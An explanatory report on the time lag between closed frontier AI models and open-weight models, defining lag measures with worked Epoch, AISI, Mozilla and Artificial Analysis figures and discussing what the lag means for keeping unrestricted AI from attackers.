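# How far open-weight AI models trail closed frontier models, and what the lag means for keeping unrestricted AI from attackers

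## What open weights are and how a lag in months is calculated

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is stored as a file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful text, code or analysis. Some recent models have around a trillion weights. Anyone with the file, the software to run it and enough computing power can use the model.

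An open-weight model is one whose weights file the developer publishes, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on the developer's own servers, and people can use it only through a chat page or a programming interface (API) that the developer controls. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, and so are many models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Some companies release both kinds. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, while Alibaba keeps its Qwen Max models closed.

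The best closed models have so far been ahead of the best open ones, and researchers usually express the lag in months. Published figures run from about two months to well over a year, partly because they cover different models and partly because they define the lag differently. The lag matters for security because, while only closed models have a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a company's network unaided, their developers can monitor who uses it and refuse them, which nobody can do once an open-weight model has the skill.

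### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists what the developer of a closed model can do about misuse: detect and disrupt it, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. These measures work because every request passes through the developer's machines. When someone runs a downloaded copy of a model, the developer receives no requests, so it cannot see misuse or ban the user. Removing the file from its site does not disable copies that people have already downloaded. Training a model to decline harmful requests still affects downloaded copies, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily.

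Licences do not change this much. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tracks AI progress, sorts the open-weight releases in its table of models into unrestricted, restricted use and non-commercial, based on what their licences allow, but a criminal can ignore a licence. In this report, unrestricted AI means a capable model that its user can run without working safeguards, whatever its licence permits.

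People want open weights for the same properties that worry security agencies. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own computers and send no data outside. A company can adapt the model to its task and rely on it, since no provider can alter or retire it. Some safety research also needs the weights, including some done by AISI staff.

The aim of denial is to keep unrestricted AI above a given level of capability out of attackers' hands. It applies only above a given level because nobody proposes to take back the open models that already exist. Denial can begin when a closed model first reaches that level, and it ends at the latest when an open model does. It may end sooner if someone steals the closed model's weights or finds a reliable way around its safeguards, so the lag between closed and open models is the longest that denial can last. The period of denial is called the preparation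 window, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable tool without the safeguards.

### Four measures of the same distance

Suppose every model has a score on one common scale. The closed frontier, $C(t)$, is the best score reached by any closed model released by day $t$, and the open frontier, $O(t)$, is the best score reached by any open-weight model released by then. Neither can fall over time. $T_C(s)$ is the first day on which the closed frontier reached score $s$ or higher, and $T_O(s)$ is the first day on which the open frontier did. Four quantities follow from these definitions.

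- The lag at release belongs to one open model $m$, with score $s_m$ and weights published on day $d_m$. It runs back to the first day a closed model had reached that score: $L(m) = d_m - T_C(s_m)$.
- The current lag takes the best open model on day $t$ and measures back from that day: $K(t) = t - T_C(O(t))$.
- The catch-up time belongs to a capability level $s$. It runs from the day a closed model reaches the level to the day an open model first matches it: $U(s) = T_O(s) - T_C(s)$.
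- The score gap is a difference in points on one date: $G(t) = C(t) - O(t)$.

The lag at release is fixed on the day the weights come out. The current lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so between open releases $K(t) = L(m) + (t - d_m)$, where $m$ is the leading open model, $L(m)$ is its lag at release and $d_m$ is its release date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), gives an example. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same level. On 3 December Kimi still led the open models, and its current lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed.

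### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's May 2026 table has the data needed to calculate all four. It lists most major models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that Epoch estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). The first GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of 125.96, and GPT-5 has 150.00.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and its ECI is 151.60. The first closed model in the table to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with an ECI of 153.45. The lag at release is the 153 days between those dates. By 28 May, the last day of the period Epoch analysed, no open model in the table had scored higher than K2.6, so the current lag had grown to 191 days.

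The catch-up time is instead how long open models take to reach a closed model's level. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.00, on 7 August 2025. Kimi K2.6, released 256 days later, was the first open model in the table to reach that score.

The score gap depends on the date chosen. On 20 April the best closed score was GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.73, 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35 and widened the gap to 7.75 points. Over the same three days, the current lag rose only from 153 to 156 days.

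The rest of the table supports these figures, but some models have no score and could change them. Before Gemini 3 Pro, the highest closed score was GPT-5 Pro's 150.21, well below Kimi K2.6's. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.16, but it came out on the same day as Kimi K2.6, so counting it as open would not change the date on which open models reached GPT-5's level. Two closed systems from the summer of 2025, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, have no score, and the lag at release would be longer if either rated above 151.60. MiniMax-M2.7, an open model from March 2026, also has no score, and a high enough one would shorten the catch-up time.

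Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 with an ECI of 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5. That difference is negligible, because Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 146.38 to 157.62. The table leaves GLM-5.1's access status blank. If it is open-weight and counts as matching GPT-5, the catch-up time drops from 256 days to 243.

### Why catch-up time is never the shorter of the two

The same release gave 153 days by one measure and 256 by the other. The first figure is lower because open models improve in jumps. A new one rarely matches an older closed model exactly. It usually surpasses that model and comes closer to what closed developers have done more recently.

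Let $m$ be the first open model to reach some level $s$. Then $d_m = T_O(s)$, and the model's own score $s_m$ is at least $s$. The closed frontier cannot have reached the higher score before it reached the lower one, so $T_C(s_m) \geq T_C(s)$. Therefore

$$U(s) = d_m - T_C(s) \;\geq\; d_m - T_C(s_m) = L(m).$$

The two measures differ by $T_C(s_m) - T_C(s)$, the time the closed frontier took to rise from level $s$ to the open model's score, $s_m$. For Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5, that is the 103 days between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The measures agree only when the same closed release was the first to reach both scores.

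Catch-up times vary among the levels that Kimi K2.6 reached in the same jump. The time is 195 days for GPT-5 Pro's 150.21 and 153 days for anything above that, up to 151.60. The lag at release is the shortest catch-up time among all the levels an open model newly reaches, because the lower levels had been out of reach for longer.

The difference can be enormous. The table below applies the formulas to three open releases, using the dates and scores that Epoch AI lists.

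| Open model and date | ECI | First closed model at that score | Lag at release | Older closed level it was first to match | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | 129.05 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 33 days | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 (125.96) | 497 days |
| Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 148.22 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 173 days | o3, 16 April 2025 (147.27) | 286 days |
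| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150.00) | 256 days |

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the model was about a month behind the frontier. It was also the first open model as good as the original GPT-4, which had come out more than sixteen months earlier. TIME reported the longer lag in 2024 as "about 16 months". The two figures give very different impressions of how long a capability stays closed.

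### What counts as a match

All four formulas treat scores as exact, but scores contain errors. Because the closed frontier moves in steps, a small error can shift the matched date by months. For example, on the index Raschka uses, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days at release, counting from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. On the ECI, GPT-4o scores 0.14 points below Llama, too low to count, and the next closed model that does count came out five weeks later, so the lag is 33 days.

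Epoch allows for this with a tolerance. It resamples its benchmark results at random many times, with replacement, recalculates every score each time, and counts an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the draws. This is lenient towards open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, its average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six. Both rules are defensible, since the first identifies the latest record-holding closed model that the open model might equal, and the second identifies the latest one it probably beats.

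Even the strict version leaves a choice about which release to count back to. Kimi K2.6 outscored GPT-5 Pro, which set the closed record on 7 October 2025, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which took the record on 18 November. Its lag is 195 days if counted from the release of GPT-5 Pro, the last record-holder it beat, and 153 days if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first that beat it. The formulas above use the second convention. Choices like this are often enough to explain a difference of a month or so between two estimates.

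The choice of test matters more than any of this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, puts open models four months behind on general capability in May 2026, six to seven months behind on hacking in October, and about seven months behind on judging photographs of half-built furniture. A lag is always measured on a particular test, so a small lag on a general index is weak evidence of a small lag in, say, writing exploits.

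### Which measure matters for denial

Catch-up time is the measure that matters for keeping a capability from attackers. It is how long open models take to reach the level at which closed models first became able to do the harmful thing. If that level had been GPT-5's, defenders could have kept the capability from attackers for 256 days. The 153-day figure measures how old the capability was that everyone received on 20 April.

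The headline figure is still usually the lag at release or something close to it. Raschka reports lags at release. AISI identifies an earlier closed model that performs like the open one and measures the time between their releases. The online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* makes an equivalent comparison for 23 record-setting open releases. Epoch averages the current lag across every day, with the tolerance described above, so its figure also includes the days spent waiting for the next open release.

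The habit is reasonable because a lag at release can be calculated as soon as someone has tested the model, whereas a catch-up time exists only once an open model has caught up, and no open model has reached the levels people worry about most. On 28 May 2026 no open model in Epoch's table had matched Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.45, so the catch-up time for that level was known only to exceed 191 days. That figure is the current lag, which is the age of the oldest closed record that open models have yet to match, and so the least time that denial of that level could have lasted. An average over only the finished catch-ups would be too short, because the unfinished ones tend to be long.

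For planning, the lag at release is a cautious estimate. It measures how long open models took to match closed models at the new open model's highest capability level, so defenders had at least that long for every lower level the model newly reached. The next model's lag could be shorter, however, and the lag at release is not the typical time a capability stays behind controls, which can be longer.

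The score gap is the least useful measure here. Converting points into days requires knowing how fast the closed frontier is moving, and an eight-point gap on an index is not enough to tell whether the dangerous level lies between the open and closed models' scores. The gap does give a rough idea of how much stronger defenders' tools are than attackers' on a given day, provided the defenders have access to the best closed model.

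### Two things the dates leave out

The formulas count the lag from a closed model's release. By then its developer has trained and tested it and perhaps used it for months, and some models are never released. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories hold back some of their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Partly for this reason, it expects its own estimate to understate the lag. Raschka gives the same caution about his figures.

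The size of the effect is hard to know from outside, but Epoch's table gives one example. It lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and the version Epoch scored as released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. If the December system was already as good as the April one, which the table doesn't show, the catch-up time for o3's level was 403 days rather than 286.

Those extra days may not help defenders. While a model stays inside a laboratory, attackers cannot use it unless they steal it, but a hospital's security team cannot use it either. Time before release makes open developers look further behind than the measured lag suggests, but it may give nobody outside the laboratory more time to prepare. That depends on what the laboratory does with the time, such as whether it uses the model to find flaws in widely used software and reports them.

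The other omission is the delay before an open model's weights are published. A developer may offer a model through its own interface first and publish the weights weeks later. Until then, the model is closed for this report's purposes, because the developer can monitor it, restrict it or decide not to publish the weights. In 2026, for example, AISI wanted to include Moonshot's Kimi K3 in its comparison of hacking ability but had to wait, because Moonshot had said it would publish the weights at the end of July.

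When a model's weights come out after its interface opens, an index that uses the interface date understates both the lag at release and the catch-up time by the length of the delay. Raschka avoids the problem by counting from the day the weights became public. Epoch's table gives one release date for each version of a model, so readers have to trust that it is the date the weights came out. If the weights of Kimi K2.6 had followed its interface by three weeks, the 153 days would be 174 and the 256 would be 277. Defenders can use the weeks between the interface opening and the weights coming out, because they already have closed models at least as good, but they can't use the months a closed model spends inside a laboratory.

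## Estimates from public benchmark indices, 2023 to 2026

Most published estimates of the lag use public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download and run. These tests cost little to repeat, and developers report many of the scores themselves, so outsiders can compare models going back several years. The main reason to distrust the results is that developers can train their models for these tests.

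### About a year, in 2024

Epoch AI published *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* in 2024. Ben Cottier, the report's lead researcher, told TIME that the best open model performed as well as closed models had about a year earlier. Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match GPT-4, the standard at the time. The report also compared training compute, which a later section covers.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and AI, analyzed the same years in August 2026. For each era it took four benchmarks, set the best result on each to 100 and averaged the four with equal weights. In 2023 Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on this composite against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to SemiAnalysis, open models closed that gap only in July 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B, about 20 months after ChatGPT launched on GPT-3.5. SemiAnalysis counts DeepSeek V3 as matching GPT-4o in December 2024, 227 days after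 OpenAI released GPT-4o, although DeepSeek V3 scored slightly lower (94.1 against 95.5).

Some early comparisons measured the gap in accuracy rather than time. On a page last updated in February 2025, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that was then the best downloadable one, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions) and by 29 on MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics). Those gaps went out of date within weeks. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and by the end of that month Epoch AI was describing R1 in its newsletter as a rival to o1.

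### How the ECI turns many tests into one score

Epoch's later estimates use the ECI. The method behind it is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model $m$ has a capability $\theta_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $\delta_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The share of questions that the model should get right is

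$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(\theta_m-\delta_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half the questions right. The fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores, and a model's fitted capability is its ECI. Two models can be compared even if they took none of the same tests, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

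The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula rearranges to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b(\theta_m-\delta_b)$, so on any one benchmark a fixed difference in points multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor. If a benchmark's slope $\alpha_b$ is 0.1, for example, a model eight points ahead has about 2.2 times the odds, and gets 69 per cent where the weaker model gets 50.

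Epoch AI estimates all its scores in one fit, so new benchmark results change the scores of old models. In October 2025, o3 scored about 144, six points below GPT-5. In the May 2026 table, o3 scores 147.27 and GPT-5 still scores 150. Part of that change may come from Epoch now giving each model one score across all its settings, where the older table scored each setting separately.

Revisions of this size can change the estimated lag. On the October scores, Llama 3.1 405B is just below GPT-4o, so its lag at release is 71 days instead of the 33 given earlier.

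### October 2025: about three months

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI plotted the best score of any model and the best score of any open model over time, then averaged the time between the two lines across every score level that both covered. An open model counted as catching up if its score was not significantly lower, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

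The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch rounds this to 3 in its headline. The gap in scores averaged 7 ECI points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The gap sometimes closed completely. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

An average gap of seven points is larger than an average lag of 3.5 months would suggest. The best closed score rose from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023 to GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, about 10 points a year, so seven points is more than eight months of progress. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two gaps are averaged. The point gap is averaged over days, so it includes hundreds of days in 2023 when no open model came near GPT-4. Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, is 13 points below GPT-4 on the May 2026 scores. The time gap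 is averaged over score levels, and GPT-4's level is a very small part of the scale, so the time open models took to reach it has little effect on the average. The time average also leaves out levels that no open model had yet reached, including GPT-5's.

Missing scores also affected the result. In October 2025 the best open model with an ECI was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.63, more than ten points below GPT-5. Epoch warned that this gap probably looked too large, because newer open models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 did not have enough results for a score. The warning was right. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 had no score in October but has 145.81 in the May table, only 4.2 points below GPT-5. The missing score for gpt-oss-120b did not affect the gap, since that model now has 140.79, below R1's revised 142.19.

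### December 2025: four to eight months

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) puts the lag at four to eight months. The two ends of the range come from different tests. Both are catch-up times, measured from the release of each record-setting closed model to the release of the first open model that matched or beat it.

The four-month estimate comes from version 2.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual ability. The eight-month estimate comes from the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete unaided with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's tasks cover software, machine-learning engineering, cyber security and reasoning. The institute calls the eight-month estimate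 an upper bound.

It offers two possible reasons for the difference. Developers of the leading open models may put more effort into well-known benchmarks, or open models may be weaker at long tasks that need many steps. If developers are tuning for well-known benchmarks, every general index makes open models look better than they are. If the weakness is in long tasks, the lag is longest in the kind of work a hacker would want an AI system to do, because breaking into a network takes many steps.

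The UK AI Security Institute found that the gap narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025. After that, its size depended on the test. In the third quarter of 2025, several closed models still had no open equal. If the four-month average covers only closed models that open models had already matched, it understates the lag, for the reason given in the previous section.

### May 2026: four months, or six

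For its next estimate, Epoch AI changed its method and averaged the current lag over each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average gap was four months and 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch describes this gap as slightly larger than the one it found in October. The two time figures are weak evidence for that, because October's was averaged over score levels rather than days, and because four months is well inside October's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

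Within those five months, by the scores in Epoch's table, the point gap widened from 6.0 points on 27 January, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, to 9.5 points on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. It stayed there until Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April, unless GLM-5.1 counts as open.

The 8-point gap and the four-month lag also fit together badly. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, 8 points takes 6.4 months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to 5.6 to 8.8 months, which excludes four months. Epoch also likens 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which again implies a lag longer than four months, because OpenAI released those models 259 days (about 8.5 months) apart.

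The tolerance explains most of this. Without it, the lag is six months, close to the 6.4 months calculated from the points. At 15 points a year, four months corresponds to five points, so the tolerance in effect adds about three points to the open model's score. Noise of that size is plausible, since the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28.

Jumps in the closed frontier account for some of the rest. The closed record rose from 150.21 to 153.45 with Gemini 3 Pro, so an open model that scored 150.3 and one that scored 153.4 would get the same lag, although they are about three points apart. Converting points into months with a yearly average smooths out these jumps.

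For judging how long unrestricted AI can be kept from attackers, six months is the better central estimate of the current lag on this index. The lag might be as short as four months if the noise favours open models. Epoch expects its figure to understate the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which the next section covers.

*How far behind are open models?*, another analysis from May 2026, has the same title as Epoch's 2024 report. It uses 17 benchmarks, nine of them public, with about 110 data points in all. On the public benchmarks, open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months. The gap had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

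### Artificial Analysis data and a forecast for 3 December 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes scores for hundreds of models, so outsiders can calculate the lag themselves. Bulatov did this in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, with data up to 17 June 2026. He used version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index for every model, including those from 2023. Of the 324 models, 23 set a new high score for open models when they came out, and he calculated the lag at release for each of those.

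The longest lag on Bulatov's chart is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which he matches to Claude 3 Opus. The shortest is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which he matches to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most recent is 3.4 months, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. He adds that GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

Bulatov's figure for DeepSeek V3 is very different from the ECI figure. Epoch's October 2025 table gives DeepSeek V3 a score of 132.34, and the first closed models to score higher were o1-preview and o1-mini, both released on 12 September 2024, which makes the lag 105 days. The figures probably differ because version 4.1 consists of tests hard enough for 2026 models, on which older models all score near the bottom. Bulatov warns that this makes the order of the 2023 models noisy. He removed one model, Solar Mini, by hand because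 the index placed it above open models that had been stronger when it came out.

The record low of 2.2 months also depends on the choice of index. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no score in Epoch's May table, so Epoch's four-month estimate doesn't include it. If its ECI equaled Sonnet 4.6's 152.58, its lag would be 157 days, more than twice Bulatov's 66, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.45 three months before Sonnet 4.6 came out. The two indices roughly agree on which models are good, but they rank closed models in a slightly different order, which is enough to move the matched date by three months.

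Five days after Bulatov's data ends, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, used the same source to predict when the lag would close, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. He plotted the current lag on the Intelligence Index, saw it shrink steadily from the summer of 2024, and fitted a straight line that reached zero on that date. He was half joking, and the rest of his post undermines the forecast, because when he repeated the calculation for 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes, the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period.

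Most of the improvement had come from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures it rose moderately. The 18 measures also overlap, which weakens their average. They include the Intelligence Index, separate indices for coding, mathematics and agentic work, and individual tests of the same skills. Still, a single straight line is a poor fit for a lag that fell sharply in coding and rose in most other fields.

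Raschka published his own calculation on the day Dborin's line reached zero. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because its scale stays the same over time, whereas the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Kimi's lag was 93 days, up from 64 at its release.

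So the best open-weight models did not arrive on the forecast schedule. The flat average of just under five months was also about two months longer than Raschka's 93 days, but it came from different tests, so the comparison is loose. The Intelligence Index does not support the forecast either. In November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47.

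Raschka's other figures for the lag at release are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. Ergo was the best American open model but did not set a record for open models overall. Its lag had grown to 177 days by 3 December, so the leading American and Chinese open models were about three months apart. Someone who tracked only American releases would have concluded that open models were six months behind.

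### Mozilla's estimate and the "three to six months"

The same Tom's Hardware article attributes to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, a September 2026 estimate that open models were three to six months behind. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a more specific figure of about 4.4 months, alongside Epoch's estimate of four months. The French article *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois* also reports 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's own headline that September was *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

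Mozilla got the figure by fitting curves to METR's time horizons. The best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, explained this as a seven-hour job for the open model against a twelve-hour job for the closed one. To turn the ratio into time, one needs to know how fast the closed horizon grows, and Mozilla has it doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is then

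$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months.}$$

The estimated lag depends heavily on the doubling time. The same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months if closed models' horizons doubled every four months, and 5.6 months if they doubled every seven. That is close to the three to six months in Tom's Hardware, so that range fairly reflects the uncertainty, whatever its origin. The same article's "up to nine months" is a guess about how far Chinese models might fall behind under tighter export controls and defences against distillation, not a measured lag.

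Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months, around August 2027. This extrapolation deserves the same caution as Dborin's. The UK AI Security Institute had used METR's data a year earlier to put an upper bound of eight months on the lag. The drop from eight months to 4.4 could reflect real progress or only the switch from matching pairs of models to fitting curves.

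Mozilla also reports score gaps for 1 September 2026, when the best open model was five points behind on the ECI (about four months at 15 points a year) and three points behind on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 that same day. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. A score gap on one day is therefore weak evidence of how far open models trail. In November, for example, the difference on the Intelligence Index was 18 points, measured with a changed method.

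Its first edition, in July, used another measure, Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Mozilla announced that the performance gap had narrowed to 3 per cent. According to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a Japanese summary of that edition, the gap fell from 8.04 per cent in January 2024 to 0.5 per cent in August 2024, then widened to 3.3 per cent by March 2026, so whether it narrowed depends on the starting date. Open models were nearly level with closed ones in coding, following instructions and general knowledge. The gap was concentrated in reasoning, searching long documents and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own.

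### The estimates side by side

The table lists the estimates in order of publication. The measures are those defined in the previous section.

| Date | Source | Index or tests | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch's report, in TIME | Model performance | Time behind closed models; catch-up with GPT-4 | About 12 months; about 16 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Average catch-up time, with tolerance | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3); 7 points (0 to 14) |
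| December 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Intelligence Index v2.2; METR time horizons | Catch-up time | 4 months; at most 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Average current lag | 4 months with tolerance, 6 without; 8 points (7 to 11) |
| May 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | Lag at that date | 4 to 6 months |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index v4.1 | Lag at release | 9.8 months at the widest, 2.2 at the smallest, 3.4 for the latest |
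| June 2026 | Dborin | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | Monthly current lag | Flat at just under 5 months; zero by 3 December on one index |
| August 2026 | SemiAnalysis | Composite of four benchmarks per era | Catch-up time | About 20 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 7.5 for GPT-4o |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | METR time horizons | Ratio of task lengths, converted to months | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index v1 | Lag at release; current lag | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days; 93 days |

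### The trend since 2023

The estimated lag had one large fall. Open models took 14 to 20 months to match GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the estimate. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to six months, with most near four or five. Part of the fall comes from a change of measure, since the early figures are catch-up times for famous models and many of the later ones are lags at release. But catch-up times measured on the ECI alone also fell. Llama 3.1 405B took 497 days to match GPT-4, and Kimi K2.6 took 256 days to match GPT-5.

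Whether the lag grew or shrank after mid-2024 depends on the index. On the ECI, the lag at release grew from one or two months for Llama 3.1 405B to three and a half for DeepSeek V3 and five to six for the two Kimi models of early 2026. On version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, it shrank over much the same period, from almost ten months to between two and three and a half. On the Progress Index, the lags for successive record-setting releases were 71, 130, 95 and 64 days, with no trend.

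Two measures can show opposite trends even on the same index. From Llama 3.1 405B to the two Kimi models, the ECI lags at release grew while the catch-up times shrank. Open developers were reaching levels that closed models had long held more quickly, but their newest models were further behind the latest closed release than Llama had been in the one month it was close. For keeping unrestricted AI from attackers, the shrinking catch-up times are the measure that matters.

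The starting date matters as much. From March 2023, the lag falls by two thirds or more. From July 2024, when Llama was almost level, or from January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, it holds steady or widens on most measures. January 2025 is a particularly awkward starting point because the lag was at its lowest then in the analysis of 17 benchmarks, but had peaked a month earlier on Bulatov's chart.

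These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the lag is now changing by a month or two a year. Epoch's interval for its 2025 figure is more than four months wide, and two respectable indices can give lags six months apart for the same open model. A line through the estimates since 2023 slopes towards zero mainly because the lag shrank before 2025, so it is a weak basis for forecasting when open models will catch up.

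## Estimates from private and unpublished tests

Apart from the figures based on METR's time horizons, the estimates so far come from public tests, which developers can train their models for. If open developers do this more than closed ones, the measured lag is too short. Private tests are a check on this because their owners withhold the questions or the answers.

### How a model can score well without the matching ability

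The simplest way is memorisation. Developers train models on text from the web, which contains many copies of any popular benchmark in code repositories, papers and forum posts. Unless the developer filters out those copies, the model memorises some of the answers. Suppose a model can really solve half of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of all the questions, spread evenly across those it can solve and those it can't. It scores 50 per cent plus a fifth of the other 50, which is 60 per cent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the value used earlier to explain the ECI, going from 50 to 60 per cent adds about four ECI points. At 15 points a year, that makes the model look about three months more advanced than it is.

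A developer can also raise a benchmark score without copying any questions. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks that a program can grade and is trained to repeat whatever earned a good grade. SemiAnalysis warns that model makers can easily improve their results on public benchmarks by building many practice tasks that closely mimic the benchmark's own. The model gets better at tasks of that form, but the gain may not carry over to other work.

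Designers usually release a benchmark while the best closed models still do badly on it. By the time an open developer trains a model to match those closed models, the test may have been well known for a year, which gives the open developer more opportunity to overfit (do well on a test for reasons specific to that test) than the closed developers had. Closed developers are also tempted to overfit their next models, so overfitting shortens the measured lag only if open developers do more of it. If the lag is longer on private questions, that would be evidence that they do.

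### Nine public benchmarks against eight private ones

The May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, whose public half gave a lag of four to six months, made this comparison directly. The public tests were:

- GSM8K, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics)
- MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (knowledge and science questions)
- Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench (programming and command-line work)

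The private tests were:

- FrontierMath and its hardest tier (research-level mathematics)
- ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles)
- SimpleBench (trick questions that need common sense)
- WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks)
- FictionLiveBench (questions about long stories)
- METR's time horizons

For each benchmark the analysts set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. They dated each result to the open model's release. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each counted as a gap of 4.3 months in January 2025. If the same two models met at several thresholds of one benchmark, the analysts counted the pair once. They excluded a threshold when an important model had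 no score and would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these judgements, and the analysts sometimes overruled it, always to include a data point it had excluded. The final set had about 110 data points.

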